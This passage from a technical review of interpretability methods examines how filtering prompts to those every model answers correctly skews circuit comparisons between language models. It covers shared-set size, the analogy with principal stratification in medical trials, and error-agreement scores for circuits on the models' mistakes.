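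This kind of agreement is a poor guide to the size of a shared set, because it counts only questions that both models failed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The number of models also matters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four of its models failed the same 6 of 46 GPQA questions, whereas Chen found no question that all 52 models failed.

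Agreement on wrong answers affects how many lucky guesses remain in a shared set. If three models guess independently among four options, all three will be right on only one in 64 questions on average, so keeping only the questions they all get right should remove most lucky guesses. But if the models prefer the same option, they will all be right whenever that option is correct. Chen also gave models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the number of questions every model got wrong rose from 0 to 10. Some of the right answers on the multiple-choice version therefore depended on seeing the options.

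High overlap also does not show that models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

### Easier prompts and the influence of the weakest model

A hypothetical pool of 500 easy and 500 hard prompts shows how keeping only the prompts that all three models answer correctly changes the mix of easy and hard. Model A gets 100% of the easy prompts and 90% of the hard ones right, model B 90% and 58%, and model C 80% and 40%. Their overall accuracies are 95%, 74% and 60%, as before. Within each type of prompt, the models' successes are independent.

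| Prompts kept | Easy | Hard | Total | Share that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| A's retained set | 500 | 450 | 950 | 47% |
| B's retained set | 450 | 290 | 740 | 39% |
| C's retained set | 400 | 200 | 600 | 33% |
| A and B | 450 | 261 | 711 | 37% |
| A and C | 400 | 180 | 580 | 31% |
| B and C | 360 | 116 | 476 | 24% |
| A, B and C | 360 | 104 | 464 | 22% |

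The shared set for all three models has a smaller proportion of hard prompts than any model's own retained set. It also contains more than the 422 prompts expected from the overall accuracies, because all three models do better on the easy prompts.

The weakest model shrinks the shared set the most. Leaving out C would increase the set from 464 prompts to 711, while leaving out A would add only 12. Researchers should therefore think carefully before including a weak model just to cover a wider range of sizes. Mueller and colleagues describe GPT-2 small as much less capable than the other models in their benchmark, and suggest that it may rely on different mechanisms. But a small model isn't always the weakest on a given task. In the animacy study, GPT-2 small retained more pairs than Gemma or Qwen.

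Adding a model can also change results for the models already in the study. Suppose that an attention head has the same effect in A and C, but its effect in B is 0.3 higher on hard prompts. The gap between A and B is 0.15 on the full set and 0.37 × 0.3, or 0.11, on the set shared by A and B. Adding C to the comparison lowers the gap to 0.07, although neither A nor B has changed. If researchers publish which prompts each model got right, others can recalculate the shared set for any group of models and see such changes.

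In some tasks, the shared set could leave out a whole type of prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found circuits for individual subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. If one model in a comparison failed on every template in one group, the shared set would exclude that group, and the comparison would miss the circuits the other models use for those prompts.

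### Noise and confidence

A shared set can be too small to give a stable circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's estimated score across prompts is often larger than its mean. If the two are equal, the average over n prompts has a standard error of 1/√n of the mean, which is 4.5% for 500 prompts. In the sycophancy study, only 7.3% of the exam questions were answered correctly by all 49 checkpoints. At that rate, a pool of 1,000 prompts would leave 73, with a standard error of 12%. An edge whose true score is 10% above the cut-off would usually enter the circuit with 500 prompts, but could easily be left out with 73.

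Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average edge overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples of the prompts. Researchers can reduce the noise by writing more prompts. To get 1,000 shared prompts, they would need to write about 2,200 at the rate in the three-model example, or about 13,700 at the checkpoints' rate. The extra prompts would not make the shared set more typical of the task.

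Models can also get the same prompt right with very different confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) points out that error consistency doesn't capture this difference. In its example, one model assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to two options, and another assigns 0.51 and 0.49. Both choose the same option, but the logit differences are 4.6 and 0.04. If that option is correct, the prompt enters the shared set, even though a tiny change could reverse the second model's answer. The paper's own measure, CAPA, accounts for confidence by using the probabilities.

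### The parallel with patients who survive

A shared set of prompts is like the group of patients who would survive under either of two treatments. *Causal Inference* (2017) gives the example of a trial that measures quality of life, which is undefined for patients who have died.

James Robins proposed estimating the effect in this group in 1986, and *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces how the group later became known as a principal stratum. Principal stratification divides patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, which gives four groups. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) calls the first group always-survivors. Each has an equivalent for two language models:

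| Patients | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Would survive with either treatment | Both models are right |
| Would survive only with the new treatment | Only model A is right |
| Would survive only with the old treatment | Only model B is right |
| Would survive with neither | Both models are wrong |

Suppose that 80% of patients survive with the new treatment and 70% with the old one. The share who would survive whichever treatment they received is between 50% and 70%, by the same formula as for two models with those accuracies. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that a randomized trial reveals both survival rates but not this share.

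Statisticians can narrow the range by assuming that the new treatment never kills anyone who would have survived with the old one. The overlap is then exactly 70%. But they still can't tell which survivors in the new-treatment group would also have survived with the old one, so the data may give only a range for the effect.

Interpretability researchers who have run every model on every prompt can test the equivalent assumption, that a stronger model gets right everything a weaker one does. It fails for the animacy pairs, because Qwen's 4,300 retained pairs include 1,224 that at least one of the other three models got wrong.

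Another option in medicine is to include death in the outcome, for example by giving it the lowest quality-of-life score. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) notes that the resulting effect is well defined but mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on quality of life. Researchers would similarly mix a model's accuracy with a head's effect if they recorded that effect as zero on every wrong answer. A less accurate model would then seem to rely less on the head, even if the head worked identically in both models.

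*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) warns that the always-survivors, the patients who would survive with either treatment, may be a different group at each follow-up. Effects after one year and after five years are then hard to compare, just as results from a shared set are hard to compare before and after researchers add another model.

A shared set can show whether models work differently on prompts they all answer correctly, but not whether they differ on the task as a whole. Similarly, a treatment's effect on always-survivors, the patients who would survive with or without it, doesn't show its effect on patients whose survival depends on it.

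### Comparing models in pairs

As a compromise, researchers can build a separate shared set for each pair of models. In the example, A and B would then keep 711 prompts instead of 464, and C would not affect their comparison. B and C would gain only 12 prompts over the set shared by all three models.

The disadvantage is that results from different pairs cannot be compared with each other. With the head described above, the gap is 0.11 between B and A but 0.07 between B and C. B therefore seems to differ more from A than from C, although the head has the same effect in A and C on every prompt. The two gaps differ only because 37% of the prompts that A and B share are hard, compared with 24% of those that B and C share.

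Pairwise sets therefore suit claims about two particular models, while a ranking of several models needs one set for all of them. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from six with four models to 136 with 17. If researchers have time for only a few pairs, they can compare each model with one capable reference model. This keeps as many prompts as possible, but each gap is still averaged over a different set of prompts, so the gaps do not rank the models reliably.

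## Do circuits change when models move from their own prompts to shared ones?

In the most direct test so far, Punzo and colleagues searched for each model's circuit twice, first on the prompts that model got right and then on the prompts all four models got right. For GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, the second circuit was the same size as the first and had most of the same edges. Qwen 3 4B's second circuit was about a quarter smaller, and nearly all of its edges were also in the first.

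### The animacy task

The study tests whether language models have a circuit for animacy, the difference between living agents and inanimate things. It uses the prompt pairs introduced earlier, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the".

To write such pairs, Punzo and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for words in ten subject areas, including buildings, vehicles and cooking. Each area had 20 nouns, 10 verbs that suit a person and 10 that suit an inanimate cause, giving 10 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 pairs. The plausibility and tokenizer checks described earlier reduced these to the full set of 9,532. A pair passes the two-sign filter only if the model favours people after the first verb and inanimate causes after the second.

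The 3,076 pairs in the shared set make up most of each model's retained set:

| | Retained set | Retained pairs outside the shared set | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4,721 | 1,645 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4,734 | 1,658 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,371 | 1,295 | 30% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4,300 | 1,224 | 28% |

### The circuits from each set

For each search, the researchers ran EAP-IG on 500 pairs with a clean-minus-corrupted margin above 0.5. They kept the model's other correct pairs for testing, 3,800 to 4,234 in the first search and 2,576 in the second. Both searches used 500 pairs, so sample size cannot explain a difference between the circuits.

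EAP-IG can score several edges between the same two components, because an attention head receives its queries, keys and values separately. Punzo and colleagues combined these into one grouped edge by adding their absolute scores. They then tested circuits of increasing size, starting with the 30 highest-scoring grouped edges, and chose the smallest with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

| | Grouped edges, own prompts | Grouped edges, shared prompts | In both circuits | Edge overlap |
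|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,236 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 16,806 | 15,307 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,751 | 0.908 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 8,836 | 8,594 | 0.701 |

Qwen's overlap is lower mainly because its two circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.735 (8,836/12,017).

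The change in size is also approximate, because the researchers tested only certain sizes. Three of those tested for Qwen were 8,836, 12,017 and 16,344 grouped edges, each 36% larger than the one before, so the circuit seems to have shrunk by a single step, from 12,017 to 8,836. On Qwen's own prompts, a circuit with 8,836 edges must have had a faithfulness below 0.85, since the researchers chose the next size up. On the shared prompts, a circuit of that size reached 0.891. Faithfulness therefore rose by at least 0.04, but the number of edges needed to reach 0.85 may have changed by much less than 3,181. For the other three models, equal sizes show only that both circuits reached the threshold at the same step.

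A fairer comparison for Qwen would use the top 12,017 grouped edges from both searches. Based on the published counts, the overlap could be anywhere from 0.56, if the first circuit contained none of the 3,181 extra edges, to 0.96, if it contained all of them.

### How much change to expect by chance

The circuits of GPT-2, Llama and Gemma contain 7–13% of each model's grouped edges, so two random circuits of the same sizes would have an overlap of only 0.07 or less.

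A better baseline is how much a circuit changes when the search is repeated on a new sample of the same kind of prompts. Punzo and colleagues repeated it on three random samples from each model's own retained set. The circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0, and faithfulness was the same at each size. The overlaps between own-prompt and shared-prompt circuits, 0.84 to 0.91, fall within that range, so for three of the models there is no sign that the change in prompts affected the circuit. However, the range covers all four models and many circuit sizes, so Llama's 0.836 could still be low for Llama if the circuits from its own repeated searches overlapped more than that.

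The test is also fairly weak, because each model's own set overlaps heavily with the shared set. In a typical sample of 500 pairs from GPT-2's own set, about 326 would also be in the shared set. For Qwen, the figure is about 358. Suppose an edge scores 0.6 on the shared pairs but only 0.3 on the other pairs GPT-2 gets right. Its average on GPT-2's own set would be 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.50. That is only about a sixth lower than its score on the shared pairs, which might not be enough to remove it from the circuit.

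Researchers could strengthen the contrast by searching for circuits only on the pairs outside the shared set. Every model has at least 1,224 of these, enough for 500 discovery pairs and more than 700 test pairs. If the resulting circuits also matched the shared-prompt circuits, that would be much better evidence that the choice of prompts doesn't matter here.

The margin threshold of 0.5 is a smaller concern because it excludes only 21 to 46 pairs, or about 1%, from each model's retained set. Using only pairs with large margins could have made the two samples more alike, but this threshold keeps nearly the full range of correct answers. The pair "The robe was tailored by the" and "The robe was faded by the" has a margin between 3.4 and 4.5 in all four models, well above the threshold.

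The search prompts and the test prompts changed at the same time, which makes the small changes in faithfulness hard to interpret. Qwen's improvement could mean that the shared prompts led to a better ranking of edges, or that they were easier for any circuit to handle. Testing both of Qwen's circuits on both sets of prompts would distinguish these explanations.

### What happens to comparisons between models

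Punzo and colleagues conclude that their main result does not depend on giving each model its own most favourable prompts. Their check supports this well for the claim that each model has a circuit for the task, but it compares each model only with itself. They did not use it to recalculate their comparisons between models, and they could not have used edge overlap for this because the four models have different layouts.

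In the published figures, Qwen needs 1.74% of its grouped edges on its own prompts, far less than the other models. On the shared prompts its share falls to about 1.3%, while the other three circuits stay the same size, so Qwen's circuit is still the smallest relative to its model. The order by number of grouped edges is also unchanged, with GPT-2 lowest, then Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

The order by faithfulness does change:

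| | Faithfulness, own prompts | Faithfulness, shared prompts | Accuracy, own prompts | Accuracy, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.940 | 0.939 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.973 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.891 | 0.976 | 0.967 |

On faithfulness, Gemma falls from second place to last, and Qwen rises from last to second. Gemma also overtakes Llama on accuracy, which measures how often the circuit alone makes the right choice between people and inanimate things. These rankings don't support strong conclusions, because the differences are small and each faithfulness value depends on which circuit size first passed 0.85. But they show that the order of the models can change even when each model's result is stable. For example, GPT-2 and Gemma swap places on faithfulness although neither circuit changes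 size and neither score moves by more than 0.02.

Checking whether the study's other comparisons hold on shared prompts would require new analyses. Punzo and colleagues found that the first layer's multi-layer perceptron was among the most important components in all four models, and by a wide margin in GPT-2. Removing the 20 highest-ranked grouped edges reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06 in every model, whereas removing any other group of 20 they tried left it at 0.58 or higher. They did not repeat this necessity test, or the comparison with random edges, on the shared set.

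The high overlap makes it likely, but not certain, that the same few edges matter most on both sets. Edge overlap counts every edge in a circuit equally, regardless of rank, and GPT-2's first circuit contains 106 grouped edges that are missing from its second. Researchers could check whether the same edges rank highest by comparing the top 20 in each ranking, which would require no new experiments.

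The largest difference between models appeared when Punzo and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,000 sentence beginnings from BLiMP, a collection of English sentences for testing grammatical knowledge. The full models were right on 84–92% of these prompts. The circuits alone were right on 95% for GPT-2, 91% for Llama, 70% for Gemma and 33% for Qwen. The test prompts were the same for every model, but each circuit was found using its own model's retained set, so differences between those sets could have contributed to the gap.

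Differences in prompts probably do not explain most of the poor transfer of Qwen's circuit. The researchers suggest that the circuit may transfer badly because it is small, and Qwen's shared-prompt circuit is even smaller and consists almost entirely of the same edges. Testing the shared-prompt circuit on BLiMP would settle the question.

Each model's two circuits also come only from prompts it answered correctly. The four models failed between 50% and 55% of the full set, and Punzo and colleagues say their results don't explain those failures or show how common the mechanism is across all the prompts.

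### When the retained sets differ more

The four models had similar accuracies and succeeded on many of the same pairs, so this was a favourable case. The same study includes a less favourable one, in which Punzo and colleagues replaced the common nouns with names. The prompts ended in "by" instead of "by the", and the possible answers were about 100 names of people and 100 names of places, organisations, products and works. The researchers applied the two-sign filter again and searched for new circuits:

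| | Pairs retained, common nouns | Pairs retained, names | Circuit size, common nouns | Circuit size, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4,721 | 2,416 | 1,342 | 995 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4,734 | 926 | 16,806 | 1,358 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,371 | 4,233 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4,300 | 1,378 | 12,017 | 8,836 |

Llama's circuit is more than three times the size of Gemma's with common nouns, but only about a quarter of the size of Gemma's with names. Far fewer prompts remain for Llama than for Gemma in the version with names, so the reversal might come partly from which prompts remain. It might equally come from the new answers, which changed what the circuits had to do.

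The overlap between the old and new circuits does not settle the question. When both are cut to the size of the old one, the overlap is 0.68 for Gemma, 0.46 for GPT-2, 0.45 for Llama and 0.39 for Qwen. Gemma kept nearly as many pairs as before and its circuit changed least, which is consistent with the retained prompts affecting the circuit. But Gemma's circuit may also have changed least because Gemma handles names and common nouns more similarly than the other models do.

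A search on the shared set would help here, but Punzo and colleagues report one only for common nouns. For names, the shared set could have at most Llama's 926 pairs, which would leave out at least 78% of Gemma's retained pairs, compared with 30% before. If the models were all tested on the same 9,532 pairs and succeeded independently, the shared set would have only about 15 pairs. A search with 500 discovery pairs would be possible only if the other three models all got the same 500 of Llama's pairs right, which is more than half of them.

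Taking the same number of discovery pairs from each model can also make the test set harder for a model with a small retained set, such as Llama. Suppose that 800 of Llama's 926 pairs have a margin above 0.5. Drawing 500 of those for discovery leaves 426 test pairs, of which 126, or 30%, have small margins. If the same proportion of Gemma's retained pairs had small margins, they would make up only 15% of its test set. Small margins can also distort faithfulness, because the margin is the denominator. The most faithful of Llama's circuits for names scored 1.54 on average, while the best scores for the other models were between 1.02 and 1.03.

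### Other analyses on common prompts

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats an analysis on a shared subset of facts, but to compare methods instead of models. It studies where language models store facts, and two of its models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, are diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. For each of these two, it ranks the layers by restoring activations after corrupting the input, by using gradients, and by switching off multi-layer perceptrons. The set of correctly recalled facts differed slightly between methods. The gradient and switching-off rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the restoration ranking, and using only the facts common to all three methods changed these correlations by at most 0.01.

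Those sets were already nearly the same, so the small change is not surprising. The retained sets differ much more between models. The study used 835 facts for LLaMA-3-8B and 548 for LLaDA, counting only facts where the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 10%. At least 287 of LLaMA's facts, or 34%, are therefore missing from LLaDA's set. For this comparison, the study matched facts by the models' confidence and did not repeat the analysis on facts that all the models recalled.

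In *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), the choice of prompts does affect a comparison between models. Usama and Chang compared the internal representations of 14 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is high when two models arrange the same problems in a similar pattern, with a maximum of 1. The average over pairs of models was 0.897 on problems that both models solved, 0.935 on problems that only one solved and 0.959 on problems that both failed. A correctness filter would keep only the first group, which has the lowest average similarity.

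Whether models look more similar on hard or easy problems depends on the task. Over all 800 problems, similarity was higher on the hard ones, which at most four models solved (0.897), than on the easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.830). In mathematics, it was lower on the hard problems (0.76) than on the easy ones (0.89). Filtering for correct answers could therefore make the same models look less similar in science and more similar in mathematics.

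These results are about representations, and two models can have similar representations without using them in the same way. Usama and Chang found higher similarity between untrained models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), which means much of the similarity doesn't come from what the models have learned.

Usama and Chang's data also show how small a shared set can become when accuracies vary widely. The weakest of the 14 models solved 24.5% of the problems, so the models could have had up to 196 correct answers in common, but they had only five. The similarity on those five problems was 0.912, higher than on the easy problems as a whole. They attribute the higher similarity to the tiny sample and to how typical the problems were.

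## What do the discarded prompts show when they are kept?

A shared set leaves out every prompt that at least one model gets wrong. Researchers can keep those prompts by running each analysis on the full set and reporting the results for right and wrong answers side by side. They already have to run the models on every prompt to filter them, so the main extra work is analyzing the wrong answers.

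A single average over the full set can hide whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors, because right answers usually far outnumber wrong ones. GPT-2 small makes about 9 errors per 1,000 indirect-object prompts. Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right. Its agreement with the model over all prompts is high whether it reproduces none of the errors (98.6%) or all of them (99.5%).

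In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that a circuit's average error can hide much larger errors on some prompts. They paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured how far the circuit's next-word probabilities were from the model's on each pair. On the task of identifying indirect objects, the average distance (KL divergence, where 0 means identical probabilities) was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The test was harsher than usual because the two prompts could differ in the place and the object as well as the names. It also did not separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

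### Scoring a circuit on the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues make that separation in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Each prompt has a fixed list of candidate answers, and the model's choice is the candidate with the highest logit. The circuit agrees with the model if it chooses the same candidate, right or wrong. This gives two scores:

- Correct agreement: of the prompts the model gets right, the share on which the circuit makes the same choice.
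- Error agreement: of the prompts the model gets wrong, the share on which the circuit makes the same wrong choice.

If a circuit answers correctly where the model was wrong, the error agreement falls, because the circuit cannot explain the model's mistake. Neither score divides by a logit difference, so both avoid the tiny or negative denominators that make faithfulness hard to interpret on wrong answers.

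Zhang and colleagues used three groups of tasks. In the first, GPT-2 small chooses the indirect object of a sentence from two names. In the second, a four-layer attention-only model reads a Python function with a half-written docstring and chooses the next argument to describe from 14 candidates. The third group comes from MIB and has six model-task pairs, covering subtraction and two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 test prompts wrong, and the docstring model got 3,536 of 10,000 wrong.

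For indirect objects, they tested the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand and circuits from three automated methods: ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. The automated searches did not filter out errors or reward right answers. They tried to match the model's output probabilities on every prompt, including the ones it got wrong. These are the results when average activations replace everything outside the circuit (mean ablation):

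| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of GPT-2 small's errors, and all four circuits reproduce fewer than that. When the model chooses the wrong name, the manual circuit chooses the right one 85% of the time. The circuit is therefore slightly more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain, at about 99.4% compared with 99.1%.

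The result depends partly on the replacement values. Replacing the averages with activations from a single prompt that has three different names raises the manual circuit's error agreement to 40.6%, but lowers its correct agreement to 91.2%. Some of that gain could come from the circuit being less reliable, since a circuit that guessed would have 50% error agreement.

### Circuits that reproduce errors, and attempts to improve the others

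Error agreement can be as high as correct agreement. On the docstring task, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers under mean ablation. Guessing among the 14 candidates would match only 7%, so the circuit captures much of what leads to the wrong answers, though it still misses about a third of the errors and a third of the right answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same circuit with replacement values trained to bring its output close to the model's, correct agreement rose to 89.9% and error agreement fell to 60.0%.

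A small gap can also come from a bad circuit. For the manual docstring circuit, switching from average activations to those of a single prompt narrowed the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because correct agreement dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%. Researchers should therefore report both scores as well as the gap.

A circuit can reproduce wrong answers less often than right ones even when many of the prompts used to find it were errors. Gemma-2 2B got 430 of the 1,119 ARC-Challenge questions used in its search wrong (38.4%). With 1% of the edges, its circuit reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Only 135 of the 13,000 indirect-object prompts used to find circuits were errors, but this result suggests that the shortage may not be why those circuits missed errors.

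When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in a separate ACDC search on indirect objects, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, this would mean agreement on about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers had a similar effect, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

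### Are the errors just close calls?

A model's errors may be concentrated on prompts where its top two candidates have nearly equal logits. On such prompts, the slight disturbance from removing components can change the answer, whether it was right or wrong. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues tried to pair each error with a correct answer whose gap between the top two logits was within 0.1 of the error's, and found matches for 805 of the 884 indirect-object errors.

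| | Correct agreement, all | Correct agreement, matched | Error agreement, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, manual circuit | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Indirect objects, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B, 2% of edges | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

Close calls explain the whole gap for Llama on ARC-Challenge. Among equally close decisions, the circuit reproduces wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Close calls explain almost none of the gap for the manual indirect-object circuit, and only part of it for EAP-IG, where it shrinks from 57 points to about 40. On the easier science questions, Gemma's circuits still had a gap of 15 to 21 points at three of the larger sizes. Matching is not very informative for subtraction, because only 20 of the 56 errors could be matched.

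This matching compares right and wrong answers within one model. It does not make two models equally confident, which is a separate problem.

### Finding the missing heads

If the manual circuit misses errors because it lacks some components, restoring them should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched through 3,574 possible additions, each of which restores one attention head at one position in the prompt, and selected 63. They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong:

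| | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| With random additions of the same kind | 17.3–41.3% | not reported |
| With a constant push towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

The controls in the last two rows show that the improvement does not come merely from making the circuit larger or making it choose the repeated name more often.

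The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the original circuit but 106 fewer of its right answers, so agreement over all prompts rose by only 0.12 percentage points. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers' limit of 0.5. The same drop in the main test would have meant losing about 219 right answers, and the extended circuit would have had lower overall agreement than the original, despite reproducing five times as many errors.

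Zhang and colleagues also traced how the restored heads produce the wrong name. In one example, "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara" but the model prefers "Courtney". Some restored heads read the object word, here "bone", and their output changes the signal that normally steers later heads away from the repeated name. When the researchers replaced what the restored heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers also kept the steering signal fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

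The object word also stood out in the earlier study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, where romantic objects produced many of the largest differences between the circuit and the model. Neither study establishes which property of the object matters.

### Do errors have a mechanism at all?

A defender of filtering could reply that errors are noise. A model with fixed weights processes the same prompt the same way each time, so noise here would mean many small influences that happen to add up to a wrong answer, in a different way on each prompt. If so, a circuit that left out those influences would be a reasonable summary of how the model does the task, and discarding the errors would lose little.

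The restored heads are evidence against this for indirect objects, because the same additions recovered errors on prompts that the search had not used. However, a quarter of the errors remained missing, and the extension needed more than twice as many additions as the original circuit has heads. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso likewise found some patterns among their worst cases but described other failures as "random and inscrutable".

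An older example has a simpler explanation. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-2 Medium for the colour of one of three objects in a list. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Some of the heads that suppress the wrong name in the indirect-object task gave no useful signal on colours. The researchers made three of these heads attend to the two wrong colours, along with a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

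Merullo and colleagues had to specify which colours were wrong when they intervened on the heads, so the improvement alone does not prove that those heads caused the errors. But later heads also changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit, which makes a common cause more likely. They were also early in using both sets of prompts, reporting accuracy on all 1,000 and logit difference and attention on the 496 that the model originally got right.

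In the parentheses study, Rai and colleagues found many causes of the model errors. Most heads that raised the score of the right number of parentheses did so for only one of the four numbers, and often raised the scores of wrong answers too. One head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost every time, more often than the whole model, whose accuracy averaged 96%. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two separate groups of four heads corrected nearly all the errors with four parentheses. These results support the view that errors need not have a single mechanism, but also show that errors can be regular enough to correct.

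Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, searched for rows in the perceptrons' weight matrices whose removal corrects a model's mistakes. They used maths problems with the same structure but different names and numbers. Removing fewer than 1% of the rows raised accuracy from 0–4% to 76–94% on five kinds of problem in Qwen3-8B, and from 1–36% to 92–95% on five others in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four cases where they tried random starting sets of the same size, average accuracy stayed at or below 13.5%.

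These scores include problems used in the search, which rewarded right answers and so could have found an adjustment that works only for one wording. Liu and colleagues reworded the problems and removed the same rows. Accuracy still rose in all ten cases, by an average of 46 percentage points in Llama and 15 in Qwen, so the evidence for a recurring cause is much stronger in Llama.

Wrong answers can also be detected from a model's internal activity even when nobody has identified their cause. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, mapped which internal features influenced which others as a modified Llama-3.1-8B wrote each step of a solution. They trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from the structure of these maps. Given one wrong step and one right one, it rated the wrong step as more suspect 92% of the time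 in arithmetic, 76% in Boolean logic and 70% in word problems, where guessing would give 50%. The best alternative methods, which used only the model's output scores, reached 76%, 59% and 63%. The maps therefore contain information about errors beyond low confidence, but the patterns that indicated errors differed between tasks.

These studies make it hard to dismiss errors as noise without testing them. They also give little reason to expect one error circuit per task, let alone one that works across tasks.

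### Sorting prompts by which of two models is right

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether errors change a comparison between models, so what follows is an inference. Two models' circuits could reproduce their correct answers equally well even if one model errs because the object in the sentence throws off its answer and the other because it tends to choose the first name. Comparing them only on prompts that both models answer correctly would leave out both kinds of error and could make the models look alike.

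Filtering also removes more of a weaker model's behaviour. On the same 586 ARC-Challenge test questions, Llama-3.1 8B made 122 errors, Gemma-2 2B made 237 and Qwen-2.5 0.5B made 271. After filtering for correctness, a circuit that reproduced every right answer would have been tested on 79% of Llama's choices but only 54% of Qwen's.

Zhang and colleagues recommend sorting the prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and keeping the same groups for every circuit, circuit size and replacement method. For two models, this gives the four groups from the comparison with medical trials, and the first is the shared set. In the invented example below, model A gets 74% of 1,000 prompts right and model B gets 60%. The last group, where both models are wrong, has two rows because their wrong answers can be the same or different.

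| Group | Prompts | A's circuit agrees with A | B's circuit agrees with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 530 | 97% | 96% |
| Only A right | 210 | 90% | 35% |
| Only B right | 70 | 60% | 85% |
| Neither, same wrong answer | 110 | 55% | 25% |
| Neither, different wrong answers | 80 | 50% | 20% |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 85% | 69% |

On the shared set, the circuits look equally good. But A's circuit reproduces 55% of all of A's mistakes, while B's reproduces only 29% of B's. The bottom row also shows a difference, but it arises both because B's circuit is worse at reproducing errors and because B makes more of them. Researchers can add columns for other measurements, such as the effect of patching one head.

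The group that only A gets right is useful for explaining why A is more accurate, since both models were given the same prompts and only A succeeded. Engineers already study prompts like these when they replace a model with a newer version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines a negative flip as a prompt that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and reports flips as a share of the old model's right answers. If A were the old model in the example, the rate would be 210/740, or 28%. Flips also occur when the new model is better overall, so the group that only the weaker model gets right is rarely empty. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers flipped.

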